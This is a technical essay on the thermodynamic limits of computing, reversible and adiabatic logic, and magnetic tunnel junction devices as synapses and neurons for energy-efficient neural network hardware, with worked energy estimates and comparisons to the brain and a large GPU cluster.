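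His machine could also erase fewer bits. On 100 watts, a computer at the Landauer limit can erase 100 ÷ (2.85 × 10^-21) = 3.5 × 10^22 bits per second, which by de Garis's count is the processing rate of 3.5 million brains. So a machine with far more capacity than a brain, the modest version of the claim, doesn't need reversible computing. Silicon is nowhere near this limit. Colossus 2 uses 0.43 picojoules for each 8-bit operation, enough to erase 150 million bits at the Landauer limit.

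The limit falls in proportion to temperature, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as this saves. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reported on a superconducting memory bit at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin, that switches using an estimated five times the minimum energy. If that means the minimum at 4 kelvin, each switch uses 1.9 × 10^-22 joules. An ideal refrigerator at a room temperature of 300 kelvin needs (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, or five times the limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more work than this. Amir notes that cooling considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

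### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer uses only steps that it can undo, so it avoids the minimum heat loss that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. Flipping a bit can be undone, but AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, cannot, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. The gate leaves those two unchanged, so applying it again restores all three bits to their original values.

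A long calculation that erases nothing would fill the memory with intermediate results. Charles Bennett found the remedy in 1973, and Works in Progress illustrates it with the sum 3 + 5 = 8. An ordinary computer keeps the 8 and discards the record of which numbers produced it. Bennett's machine keeps every intermediate result, copies the 8 into blank memory, and then runs all its steps backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state. This erases nothing, but it takes roughly twice as many steps and needs extra memory while the calculation runs.

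Electronic circuits also lose less energy when their voltages change slowly, a technique called adiabatic switching. A wire that represents a 1 holds electric charge. Connecting it abruptly to a supply at voltage V turns CV²/2 joules into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. If the supply voltage instead rises evenly over a time T, the current is CV/T, and the heat released in a resistance R is the current squared × R × T, or CV² × RC/T. Doubling T halves the loss, provided T is already much longer than RC.

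Recovering a circuit's switching energy requires reversible logic. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing reversible circuits, explains that charge can flow back to the supply only along a conducting path, and that providing this path requires undoing the computation. A real circuit that loses information therefore loses the whole switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer minimum.

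The energy a chip uses per operation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a designer can save energy by running more chips more slowly, as Quanta Magazine (2025) describes. Two chips at half speed do the same work as one at full speed for about half the energy, but they cost twice as much to build.

This is awkward for de Garis, who needs the fastest possible switching and almost no heat. We can generously assume that an atom switching in a femtosecond loses its 1.03 electronvolts each time, and that the loss falls in proportion to switching speed. For 10^24 atoms to run on 100 watts, each switch must then take about 1.3 microseconds. The table compares the results.

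| Hand-held machine | Switches per second | Heat in watts | Brains, at 10^16 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis's figure, every switch erasing a bit | 10^40 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 10^24 |
| De Garis's inputs, multiplied correctly | 10^39 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 10^23 |
| Erasing at the Landauer limit | 3.5 × 10^22 | 100 | 3.5 million |
| Reversible, slowed to 1.3 microseconds | 8 × 10^29 | 100 | 80 trillion |

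The last row is the best case for his argument. The slowed machine loses nine of the 39 orders of magnitude but still has the raw speed of 80 trillion brains. However, the row assumes that every atom works perfectly. Lloyd pointed out that even a reversible computer must get rid of its errors, and that discarding each one takes at least the Landauer minimum energy. If all 100 watts went to discarding errors, the slowed machine could tolerate about one error in 20 million switches. At 10^40 switches per second, the tolerable rate would be one in 3 × 10^17.

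### What test chips have recovered

The London company Vaire Computing has combined reversible logic and adiabatic switching on a test chip called Ice River. A resonator powers the chip. Energy moves back and forth in this circuit as in a pendulum, so charge returning from the logic can drive the next step. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported that in an August 2025 test the chip drew about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

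Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures progress by a recovery factor, the energy that drives the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost. The share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/factor, so an ordinary chip, with a factor of 1, recovers none. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, says that Vaire's Ice River chip reached a factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. The adding circuit therefore recovered 29 percent of its energy, which agrees with Science News. The capacitor array, which does no computing, recovered 44 percent.

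Simulations had predicted that Vaire's chip would halve energy use. Vaire told Fortune that early tests showed it could halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified this claim when Kahn (2025) reported it in May. The comparison also involved very simple logic. Vaire co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that her team had deliberately kept it to adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row, and would work harder on the logic in a second chip. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described the company's component as promising and said that further demonstrators must follow.

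Supporters expect much larger savings. von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, gives a theoretical gain of up to 4,000 times and a date of 2027 or 2028 for a competitive chip. If a gain of that size applied to all the energy Colossus 2 uses, a synaptic operation would use about 0.2 femtojoules, less than the 0.5 femtojoules per signal that the brain uses for computation alone. That would matter a great deal for AI, but de Garis's machine would still be far off, because it needs a recovery factor of about 1.3 billion even in its slowed form, and more than 10^19 at full speed on 100 watts.

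Markov doubted in 2014 that reversible logic would save much energy in conventional chips, because they lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Ice River is partial evidence against this, since it saved energy in ordinary silicon. But a shift register has short wires, so the savings may not carry over to a processor the size of Nvidia's, which has many long ones.

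### A mind a kilometre across

If each switch loses even a tiny amount of energy, heat limits the machine's size, because doubling its width gives it eight times as many atoms but only four times the surface through which heat can leave. De Garis thought that reversible computing would remove any limit on size, because the machine would generate no heat. An asteroid 860 metres across has a surface of 2.3 million square metres, and at room temperature it radiates about a gigawatt into space. At 10^52 switches per second, each switch could lose only 10^-43 joules, a hundred-thousandth of the loss per switch that 100 watts would allow in the hand-held machine.

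Signals are also slow on this scale. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, which is 3.3 billion switching times for a femtosecond machine. Lloyd uses this ratio, the time to send a message across a computer divided by the time to flip a bit, to measure how parallel the computer's operation has to be. The ratio is around 1 for a brain, because a nerve signal moving at 10 metres per second crosses 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, and a fast neuron fires about once in that time. If a brain had the asteroid's ratio, a signal would take 3.3 billion × 10 milliseconds, or about a year, to cross it.

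At full speed, the asteroid would be more like a population of small machines than one mind. Each region could do an enormous amount of thinking before a signal arrived from the far side, and by the time an answer came, the question might no longer matter. This delay wouldn't hinder work that divides into independent pieces, but it means a single train of thought can't use all 10^52 switches per second.

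Markov describes a general form of this restriction, which David Fisher published in 1988. In t steps, a signal in three-dimensional space can reach a number of processors proportional to t³. Each has performed at most t steps, so together they can have contributed at most about t⁴ steps of work to the answer. A task that takes T steps in sequence therefore needs at least about the fourth root of T steps in parallel, however many processors there are. For example, a task of 10^40 sequential steps needs at least about 10^10 parallel steps. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits on computing, although it leaves out constant factors.

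But heat would limit the asteroid's speed more than signal delay would. Under the assumptions behind the slowed hand-held machine, 10^37 atoms that together give off a gigawatt of heat must take about 1.2 milliseconds per switch, roughly the length of a nerve pulse. Light crosses the asteroid hundreds of times in that time, so the machine could work as one mind after all. It would perform about 10^40 switches per second, the speed de Garis promised for a machine that fits in the hand.

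### Ultimate limits and practical ones

Lloyd's main result goes far beyond anything de Garis proposed. Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter in one litre, with all its mass converted to energy and used for computing. By E = mc², it has 9 × 10^16 joules, so the Margolus–Levitin bound allows 4E/h = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He calculated a memory of about 2 × 10^31 bits from the number of states that much energy could take up in a litre.

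Such a computer would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. If one in every 10^10 operations produced an error, it would have to shed 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd acknowledged that nobody might ever reach these limits. Moore's law would have to continue for about 250 years to reach them, and he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

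Markov, an engineer at the University of Michigan who was then at Google, reviewed the same subject with a focus on working chips and found Lloyd's limits too loose to constrain practical computers. The speed of light similarly sets a minimum of about 0.02 seconds for a flight from London to New York, which is far too short to matter to an airline. Markov preferred to rely on the industry's consensus in 2014, which was that Moore's law would end in 10 to 20 years, for both economic and technical reasons.

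The obstacles he describes mostly involve wiring, power and manufacturing. Between 50 and 80 percent of the gates in a high-performance chip were repeaters, which do no calculation. One clock cycle was already far too short for a signal to cross the chip, so designers of chips a few centimetres wide faced a mild form of the asteroid's problem. He also shows that apparent limits can be overcome when their assumptions change. Diffraction seemed to prevent 193-nanometre lasers from printing details smaller than about 70 nanometres, but manufacturers used them to make 14-nanometre chips by computing distorted masks that produced the right image.

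Physical limits rule out some designs, such as a hand-held computer that erases 10^40 bits per second at room temperature, but they can't be used to predict whether or when anyone will build the designs they allow. Lloyd's figures establish that matter could hold and process vastly more information than a brain does, which is the only physical claim de Garis's argument depends on. We can't tell from these figures whether the first machine to do so will use magnets, qubits or transistors.

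Markov gives some support to spintronics. Storing a bit as electric charge takes energy at every switch, which limits how densely active switches can be packed. He lists spin, light, superconducting currents and magnetic flux as alternatives, and finds spin particularly attractive because it promises scalable connections and dense memory that keeps its contents without power. He also warns that new devices, even those that look good individually in the laboratory, tend to run into problems with faults, wiring and the number of devices needed.

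## How a magnetic device stores a weight or acts as a neuron

Markov found spin attractive in principle, but magnetic devices will help to build large minds only if they can act as synapses and neurons using less energy than silicon. A complete machine would have to use less than about 0.86 picojoules per synaptic operation. The main candidate is the magnetic tunnel junction, which can store a weight in its resistance and, with enough current, can also behave like a neuron.

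### Reading and multiplying

A junction's magnetoresistance ratio is its high resistance minus its low resistance, divided by the low resistance (*Noise resilient leaky integrate-and-fire neurons based on multi-domain spintronic devices*). In *Synaptic Multi-Weight Wafer-Scale Domain Wall Magnetic Tunnel Junctions*, Zogbi, Giuliano and colleagues (2026) measured an average ratio of 80.2 percent in round junctions 60 nanometres across, made at the Belgian research centre Imec. By their figures, such a junction has a resistance of about 3,900 ohms when its layers are aligned and 7,000 ohms when they are opposed. The 3-microamp current they used to read the junction therefore produces a voltage of either 12 or 21 millivolts.

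When the reading voltage represents an input, reading the weight also multiplies the input by the weight. A 10-nanosecond reading at 3 microamps dissipates only 0.35 to 0.63 femtojoules in the junction, but the amplifier that distinguishes 12 millivolts from 21 usually uses much more energy.

The reading current has to stay small because even a current too weak to switch a junction makes a random flip more likely (Safranski, Sun and Kent, 2022, *A Perspective on Electrical Generation of Spin Current*).

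### Three ways to flip a magnet

Most commercial MRAM uses spin-transfer torque. Electrons that pass through the fixed layer come out with their spins mostly aligned with it. When they enter the free layer, they transfer some of this spin to its magnetisation and turn it. A current in the other direction turns it back. At best, the useful spin current is half the charge current. Safranski and colleagues report that existing junctions already exceed a ratio of 0.4, so engineers can't gain much more by raising it.

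Spin-orbit torque avoids that limit by sending the current through a strip of heavy metal, such as tungsten, under the free layer. Electrons with opposite spins drift towards opposite faces of the strip, and the spins that collect at the top face enter the free layer. The spin current flows through the whole area of the junction, while the charge current flows only through the strip's thin cross-section. For a junction 60 nanometres wide on 3.5 nanometres of tungsten, this geometry multiplies the spin current by 17. If the metal converts 30 percent of its current density into spin, the spin current is about five times the charge current, before losses at the surface.

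The write current also bypasses the fragile insulator, which helps the junction last longer. But each cell needs a second transistor, and the spins that the current delivers point horizontally. In a junction whose magnetisation points up or down, they turn the magnetisation sideways but don't determine which of the two directions it will settle in, so the designer has to add a magnetic field or some other asymmetry. Engineers can also combine spin-orbit torque with spin-transfer torque. In a simulation of a 20-nanometre cell, Pathak, Youm and Hong (2020), in *Impact of Spin-Orbit Torque on Spin-Transfer Torque Switching in Magnetic Tunnel Junctions*, found that adding spin-orbit torque cut the switching time by 80 percent and the write energy by more than 70 percent.

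Voltage control needs hardly any current. A voltage across the insulator moves charge to the surface of the free layer, which weakens the magnet's tendency to point up or down. The magnetisation then swings round a sideways magnetic field, and if the pulse ends after half a turn, the bit has flipped. The timing has to be precise, and because the same pulse flips the bit in either direction, the circuit must read the bit before writing it. A less demanding method uses the voltage only to assist another torque. *Stochastic Neuromorphic Computing Architecture* (Gao, Wang and Jiang, 2026) modelled this combination and found that it substantially reduced the current needed in the heavy metal.

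Published switching times and energies vary by orders of magnitude. Zogbi and colleagues list 90 nanoseconds and 27 picojoules for one spin-transfer device, and 2 nanoseconds and 2 picojoules for a spin-orbit device. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported 0.5 nanoseconds and 6 femtojoules for voltage control in 2016. These devices also differ in size and purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the switching method.

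### What ten years of memory costs

A stored bit lasts until random thermal motion flips it. To flip, the magnet has to get over an energy barrier E between its two directions, and the mean time this takes is

τ = τ₀ × e^(E/kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The attempt time τ₀ is roughly the time between chances for thermal motion to flip the magnet. *Survey on STT-MRAM Testing* (2020) puts it at about a nanosecond.

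Ten years is 3.15 × 10^8 seconds, or 3.15 × 10^17 attempt times. The natural logarithm of that number is 40.3, so a barrier of about 40 kT gives a mean retention of ten years. But 63 percent of such bits would flip within ten years. *Yield, Area and Energy Optimization in Stt-MRAMs using failure aware ECC* (2015) calculates that a single bit needs a barrier of about 50 kT to keep its chance of failing in ten years to 0.00876 percent. For a chip with a billion bits, Safranski and colleagues give 60 kT or more, which agrees with the formula, since ln(10^9) is 20.7 and 40.3 + 20.7 = 61.

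A mind could probably work with less stable storage than a computer needs. If 10^15 weights take 8 × 10^15 bits, a barrier of 60 kT allows about 22 million flips in ten years, or one bit in 360 million. At 50 kT, about one bit in 16,000 would flip, which many neural networks could tolerate. However, chips run hot, and the same energy barrier that equals 60 kT at 27 °C equals only 50 kT at 85 °C.

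Stability costs energy because the current needed to switch a magnet is proportional to its barrier. For spin-transfer torque, Safranski and colleagues give a formula equivalent to

I = (4e/ħ) × (α/η) × E

where e is the electron's charge and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The damping α measures how quickly the magnet's motion dies away, and η is the fraction of the current that becomes useful spin current. With α = 0.01, η = 0.4 and a barrier of 60 kT, the minimum is 38 microamps. They cite devices that need 50 percent more than the minimum to switch in 3 nanoseconds with one error in a million. That would be 57 microamps, which in a 3,900-ohm junction dissipates (57 × 10^-6)² × 3,900 × 3 × 10^-9 = 3.8 × 10^-14 joules, or 38 femtojoules.

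This is about 13 million times the Landauer limit. The barrier accounts for very little of the gap, since 60 kT is only 87 times the limit. Nearly all the energy becomes heat as the current passes through the junction's resistance. This much loss isn't physically necessary. In 2016 a group at Berkeley used external magnetic fields to lower the barrier of a small magnet before flipping it, and measured a loss close to the Landauer limit. But that measurement excluded the energy used to generate the fields.

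Lowering the barrier from 40 kT to 20 kT halves the current and so cuts the energy by three-quarters, but it also reduces the mean retention from about ten years to half a second. Shrinking the junction doesn't save energy, because the formula for the current depends on the barrier rather than the size. Smaller junctions also make it harder to keep the barrier high enough. *Highly thermally stable sub-20nm magnetic random-access memory based on perpendicular shape anisotropy* (2018) reports that the barrier in ordinary designs inevitably falls below 60 kT at diameters under 20 nanometres, and proposes a different junction shape as a remedy.

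### From two states to a graded weight

A free layer less than about 200 nanometres across normally has a single direction of magnetisation, so the junction has only two resistances. Neural network weights usually need more than two levels. To store an 8-bit weight, which has 256 levels, a designer can use eight junctions and a circuit that counts them as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Without that circuit, the designer would need 255 identical junctions in parallel. A machine with 10^15 such weights would need at least 8 × 10^15 junctions. Marrows, Barker and colleagues see this as the reason to look for a single magnetic device that can hold a graded value (*Neuromorphic computing with spintronics*). Another option is to train networks that use only two-valued weights, though these usually lose some accuracy.

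A longer free layer can hold a graded value because one part of it can be magnetized upward and the rest downward. The boundary between the two parts is a domain wall. If the wall sits a quarter of the way along, the layers are aligned in a quarter of the junction and opposed in the rest, so the total conductance is 0.25 times the aligned value plus 0.75 times the opposed one. Current pulses change the weight by moving the wall.

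Zogbi and colleagues tested this on a 300-millimetre wafer, the standard size in the chip industry. They made junctions 350, 400 and 600 nanometres long, each about five times as long as it was wide, and round 60-nanometre junctions for comparison. The round junctions had only two levels. Some devices of each longer design reached at least six levels, and one 400-nanometre device reached eight, enough for a 3-bit weight.

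The wall's stopping place, and so the resistance level, varied at random. To write a particular weight, a circuit would have to send a pulse, read the resistance and repeat until it was right. Every level appeared at least once within 25 cycles. One programming cycle took 1.17 to 6.67 picojoules, depending on the design, and 25 cycles took 29 to 167 picojoules. The eight-level result also needed an external magnet of about 20 millitesla, roughly 400 times the Earth's field, to cancel a stray field inside the device.

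Differences between devices were a bigger problem. The resistances of the 400-nanometre junctions varied by 5.7 percent from one device to the next, while the levels within a single device varied by only 0.62 percent. By the group's figures, resistance in this design is about 39 percent higher when the magnetic layers are opposed than when they are aligned, so eight evenly spaced levels would be about 5 percent apart. The same level in two devices can therefore differ by as much as two neighbouring levels in one device.

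The group then modelled a network that recognises handwritten digits. It scored 97.5 percent with unrestricted weights and 96.1 percent when every device had the same eight levels. With the measured variation between devices, its best score was 48.6 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Eight levels are therefore nearly enough for this easy task, but the devices need to be much more alike.

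In simulations, Bandekar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the randomness in where the domain wall stops by placing notches along the track at the intended positions (*Spintronic Neuromorphic Hardware Using Domain Wall-Based Neurons and Quantized Synapses*). A current pulse moved the simulated wall to the first notch in about 2 nanoseconds. Rounding a trained network's weights to the available levels lowered its accuracy from about 97 to 95 percent on digits, but from 86 to 62 percent on pictures of clothing. Further training with the rounded weights restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

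Their track is 1,500 nanometres long and 150 wide, about 80 times the area of a round 60-nanometre junction, so a graded weight stored this way takes up more space than eight ordinary junctions. Such a weight may also be hard to shrink. In *2D Spintronics for Neuromorphic Computing with Scalability and Energy Efficiency*, Plummer, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) point to simulations in which devices too small to hold more than one magnetic region lose their multiple levels.

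For training, precision is a greater obstacle than energy or wear. Updating 10^15 weights a million times each, at 29 picojoules per update, would take 2.9 × 10^10 joules, which Colossus 2 uses in about half a minute. At 25 pulses per update, each device would receive 2.5 × 10^7 pulses, well below the endurance of 10^14 cycles that Zogbi and colleagues cite for magnetic synapses in general, though they did not test their own devices for that long. But a typical training step changes a weight by far less than an eighth of its range, so most updates would be too small to register in a device with eight levels. The training system would have to keep a more precise copy of each weight elsewhere, losing part of the benefit of storing weights where the computation happens.

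### Neurons that oscillate or heat up

Neurons in deep learning commonly output zero when their weighted total is below a threshold, and a value that rises with the total above it. A tunnel junction carrying a steady current can behave similarly. At low currents, damping brings the free layer's magnetisation to rest. Above a threshold current, spin-transfer torque cancels the damping and the magnetisation keeps circling. This makes the junction's resistance rise and fall, so the junction emits a radio signal.

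Ross, Leroux and colleagues (2022), in *Multilayer spintronic neural networks with radio-frequency connections*, used junctions of this kind as neurons. In their model of a future small junction, the output is zero for currents up to 10 microamps, 0.125 microwatts at 20 microamps and 1 microwatt at 40. The output therefore curves upwards instead of rising in a straight line, but training can account for this.

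Other junctions receive the signal and act as synapses. A radio-frequency current makes the magnetisation swing, so the resistance R oscillates at the same frequency as the current I. The voltage is I × R, and the product of two oscillations in step has a constant part. This constant voltage is proportional to the power of the incoming signal, so the junction multiplies that power by a fixed number, its weight.

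That number depends on how far the signal's frequency f is from the junction's own resonant frequency f₀. Their model gives

weight = K × 2αf₀(f − f₀) ÷ [(αf₀)² + (f − f₀)²]

where K is the junction's sensitivity. The weight is zero when the frequencies match. It reaches its maximum of K when f is above f₀ by a fraction α, and −K when f is below f₀ by the same fraction. With damping of 0.01, a shift of 1 percent either way covers the whole range from −K to K.

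Each neuron emits at its own frequency, so a single wire can carry many signals to a chain of junctions, each tuned to one of them. The junctions are in series, so their voltages add up to the weighted sum. In simulations, one chain could hold 784 synapses, compared with thousands for a neuron in the brain, and still recognise digits about as well as ordinary software.

Ross and colleagues also built a network of nine junctions, six as synapses and three as neurons. It sorted pairs of radio signals into two classes with an average accuracy of 97.7 percent. This showed that magnetic neurons can drive magnetic synapses, but a computer trained the network beforehand and converted the voltage of each chain into the current for the next neuron. *Convolutions with Radio-Frequency Spin-Diodes* (2025) reports that the hardware was still limited to two synapses per neuron because the junctions' layers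 are complex.

*An Effective SNN Macro with Real-Time STDP and Dynamic LIF Model* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a junction that uses heat to imitate a biological neuron, which sends pulses. Each incoming current pulse warms the junction and lowers the current needed to flip it. The junction cools between pulses. If enough pulses arrive close together, it flips, which counts as firing, and another current then resets it. Silicon versions of this neuron usually need a capacitor to add up the pulses. Using the junction's temperature instead saves space on the chip.

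### Energy per operation

The figures in the table range from a fraction of a femtojoule to several picojoules, partly because they describe different operations and come from different kinds of evidence.

| Device and operation | Energy | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrmion device, one operation (Plummer and colleagues) | 0.14 fJ | Best case cited in a review |
| Heat-based synapse, one spike (Li and colleagues) | 6.07 fJ | Circuit simulation, with measurements of the device |
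| Radio synapse, one operation (Ross and colleagues) | 10 fJ | Projection for 20-nanometre junctions |
| Radio neuron, one operation (Ross and colleagues) | 100 fJ | Projection for 20-nanometre junctions |
| Domain-wall neuron, one spike (cited by Bandekar and colleagues) | 486 fJ | Demonstrated device |
| Domain-wall junction, one operation (cited by Bandekar and colleagues) | 508 fJ | Demonstrated device |
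| Domain-wall synapse, one programming cycle (Zogbi and colleagues) | 1,170 to 6,670 fJ | Based on measured devices |

A skyrmion is a tiny whirl in a material's magnetisation, and the number of skyrmions in a device can represent a weight. The energy figure given for a skyrmion device is 0.14 femtojoules, less than the 0.5 femtojoules per signal that the brain uses for computation alone. But this figure is a best case quoted second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than a documented measurement. The demonstrated domain-wall devices used more than 3,000 times as much energy as the skyrmion figure.

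Li and colleagues also report that their whole circuit performs 22.8 trillion operations per joule. That is 44 femtojoules per operation, about seven times their figure for a synapse. A complete machine would need more circuits, which would also use energy.

Ross and colleagues give the steps behind their projection, which makes it easier to check. They assume that a synapse must produce 1 millivolt and that a junction converts each microwatt of radio power into 10 millivolts, so the synapse needs 0.1 microwatts. Magnetisation with damping of 0.01 takes about 100 cycles to settle, or 100 nanoseconds at 1 gigahertz. Supplying 0.1 microwatts for that time takes 10 femtojoules. A neuron needs 1 microwatt for the same time, or 100 femtojoules.

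At 10 femtojoules each, 10^15 synaptic operations per second would take 10 watts, half the brain's power. Silicon as efficient as Colossus 2 would need 860 watts for the same work. Neurons would add little to the power, because each one serves hundreds of synapses. This estimate is probably the best single number in support of the 2012 claim about spintronics, but it leaves out a good deal.

The calculation leaves out the power needed to set the weights. Ross and colleagues tuned each synapse with a current of 15 to 19 milliamps in a nearby wire. At 17 milliamps, each ohm of the wire's resistance dissipates 0.3 milliwatts, about 3,000 times the projected power of a synapse. They propose tuning future junctions by voltage, using a method that retains the weight without power. The calculation also leaves out the power that the amplifiers themselves waste, and counts only what they deliver to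 the junctions.

The assumed sensitivity is optimistic too. Kurebayashi, Finocchio and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Review of spin-based computing*, put the output of such synapses at a few microvolts for inputs of around a microwatt, thousands of times less than the projection requires. At that sensitivity, an operation would use tens of picojoules, far more than on silicon. They note that junctions also supplied with a steady current have reached 4 volts per microwatt, so the target is achievable, but the steady current also uses power.

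The 10-watt figure also depends on the devices being off most of the time. If 10^15 synapses each perform one 100-nanosecond operation per second, each is on for only a ten-millionth of the time. Leaving them all on would take 10^15 × 0.1 microwatts, or 100 megawatts. Running 10^8 junctions continuously could also deliver 10^15 operations per second, but they would hold only 10^8 weights. The machine would have to keep loading new weights from memory, an energy-intensive process that magnetic synapses are meant to avoid.

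### Magnets in place of transistors

All these designs rely on transistors for control and amplification. Some researchers want to replace the transistors too, mainly to lower the voltage. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, so turning it fully on or off takes several tenths of a volt. The spins in a magnet turn together, so in principle a much smaller voltage can flip them all.

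The best-known proposal is Intel's magnetoelectric spin-orbit device, or MESO, which Sasikanth Manipatruni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2019. The input voltage charges a capacitor containing a material, such as bismuth ferrite, whose electric and magnetic order are linked. Reversing the electric order flips a magnet attached to it. To read the magnet's state, the device sends a current through the magnet into a layer that converts spin into a sideways charge current. The magnet's direction determines the direction of this sideways current, which charges the capacitor of the next device.

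Manipatruni and colleagues projected that MESO would use 10 to 30 times less switching energy than conventional transistor circuits, at a fifth of the voltage. The lower voltage would also reduce the energy lost in wires, to which Markov attributed 30 to 60 percent of a conventional chip's consumption. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so charging the same wire at a fifth of the voltage takes a twenty-fifth of the energy. If everything in Colossus 2 used 10 to 30 times less energy, a synaptic operation would take 29 to 86 femtojoules.

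Speed is the main weakness of magnetic logic. Dmitri Nikonov and Ian Young, who helped develop MESO at Intel, compared many proposed replacements for the transistor by estimating the time and energy each would need in the same circuits, such as adders. In their 2015 benchmarks, the leading low-power option was another kind of transistor, which relies on tunnelling. Magnets switched by voltage used less energy than those switched by spin-transfer torque, but both were slow because a magnet usually takes a few tenths of a nanosecond or more to reverse, compared with picoseconds for a fast transistor to switch.

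Slow switching matters less for a mind than for an ordinary processor, because neural networks can spread their work over many devices, although more devices would be needed for the same total speed. A magnet that takes a nanosecond to flip is still about a million times faster than a nerve pulse.

MESO is still at an early stage. In 2024 a team that included Intel researchers showed voltage-driven writing and electrical reading together in small devices at room temperature. But the output was far too weak to switch a following device, and logic circuits need each device to drive the next.

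## From single magnetic devices to working chips

Magnetic devices can't yet drive one another well enough to replace transistors. Existing chips therefore store the weights in magnets and do most of the other work with ordinary circuits. Their usual layout is the crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a junction wherever a row crosses a column.

### How a crossbar computes a weighted sum

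The circuit puts a voltage on each row in proportion to one of the inputs. Each junction passes a current equal to this voltage times its conductance, and the currents from all the junctions on a column add up in the column's wire. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the row voltages and G₁, G₂ and so on are the conductances along one column, the column's current is

I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

Each column of the grid produces the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 100 rows and 200 columns can perform 20,000 synaptic operations in one step without fetching any weights from a separate memory.

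Conductances can't be negative, so a single junction can't directly represent a negative weight. In *Measurement-driven neural-network training for integrated magnetic tunnel junction arrays*, Borders, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) gave each weight two junctions in neighbouring columns and subtracted one column's current from the other's. If an aligned junction has a resistance of 10,000 ohms and an opposed one 20,000, both round numbers within the range they accepted, the junctions pass 10 and 5 microamps at their reading voltage of 100 millivolts.

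A weight of +1 has its aligned junction in the positive column and contributes 10 − 5 = 5 microamps. A weight of −1 has it in the negative column and contributes −5 microamps. For a weight of 0, both junctions are opposed and their currents cancel. With three inputs at full voltage and weights of +1, +1 and −1, the positive column carries 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 microamps and the negative column carries 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. The difference is 5 microamps, which represents 1, the correct total.

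### Where a crossbar loses accuracy and energy

An opposed junction still conducts half as well as an aligned one in this example, so even a weight of 0 draws 10 microamps. In a column of 100 junctions, the current is at least 500 microamps, and flipping one junction changes it by 1 percent or less. Differences between junctions add further error. If each junction's current were typically off by 5 percent, the errors in a pair of 100-junction columns would add up to at least about 3.5 microamps, which is most of one unit of weight. Networks can often tolerate an error of this size, but it limits how small a difference between totals the chip can detect.

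Better materials have not removed the need for transistors in most magnetic crossbars. *MRAM* (Wang, Li and Jiang, 2026) gives 604 percent as the best magnetoresistance ratio at room temperature, which means that a junction's resistance is about seven times as high when its magnetic layers are opposed as when they are aligned. According to Ross and colleagues, a grid without transistors typically needs a contrast of more than 100, because current also leaks along indirect paths through neighbouring junctions. Magnetic crossbars therefore usually have at least one transistor per junction to block these paths.

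Low resistance also makes the wires a source of error. Suppose each stretch of column wire between two cells has a resistance of one ohm, and the 100 junctions on the column average 7.5 microamps each. Their currents add up along the wire and lower the voltage, so the farthest junction receives only about 72 of its 100 millivolts. Its weight then counts for 28 percent less than it should. Shorter columns reduce this error, but a machine made of them needs more circuits at the edges.

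Those circuits include converters that turn each column's current into a digital number. If inputs and weights are all 0 or 1, a column of 64 junctions has 65 possible totals, and a column of 1,000 has 1,001, which take about 10 bits to distinguish. A converter that used one picojoule per reading would add 16 femtojoules to each of the 64 operations, more than the 10 femtojoules Ross and colleagues projected for a magnetic synapse. A longer column spreads the converter's energy over more operations but needs a more precise converter, and each extra bit commonly at least doubles the energy used. Kurebayashi and colleagues identify this conversion, repeated at every layer, as the next bottleneck in energy and chip area.

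### Samsung's chip with 4,096 cells

In 2022 Seungchul Jung and colleagues at Samsung and Harvard published a 64-by-64 magnetic array that avoids large currents. Shao, Wang and Yang explain in *Efficient AI with MRAM* that the chip adds resistances instead of currents. Sixty-four 10,000-ohm junctions have a combined resistance of 156 ohms in parallel and 640,000 ohms in series, so the same voltage drives about 4,000 times less current through the series arrangement. The circuit measures how long the column takes to reach a reference voltage, which indicates the total resistance.

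Each weight and each input had one bit. According to Jung's paper in *Nature*, the array ran a two-layer network that classified about 93 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 95 percent for the same network in software. The trade site Blocks and Files reported 98 percent, but the paper shows that this figure came from emulating an eight-layer network with the chip's measured errors. The site also reported 93 percent accuracy in detecting faces, a task for which the array ran one layer of a ten-layer network.

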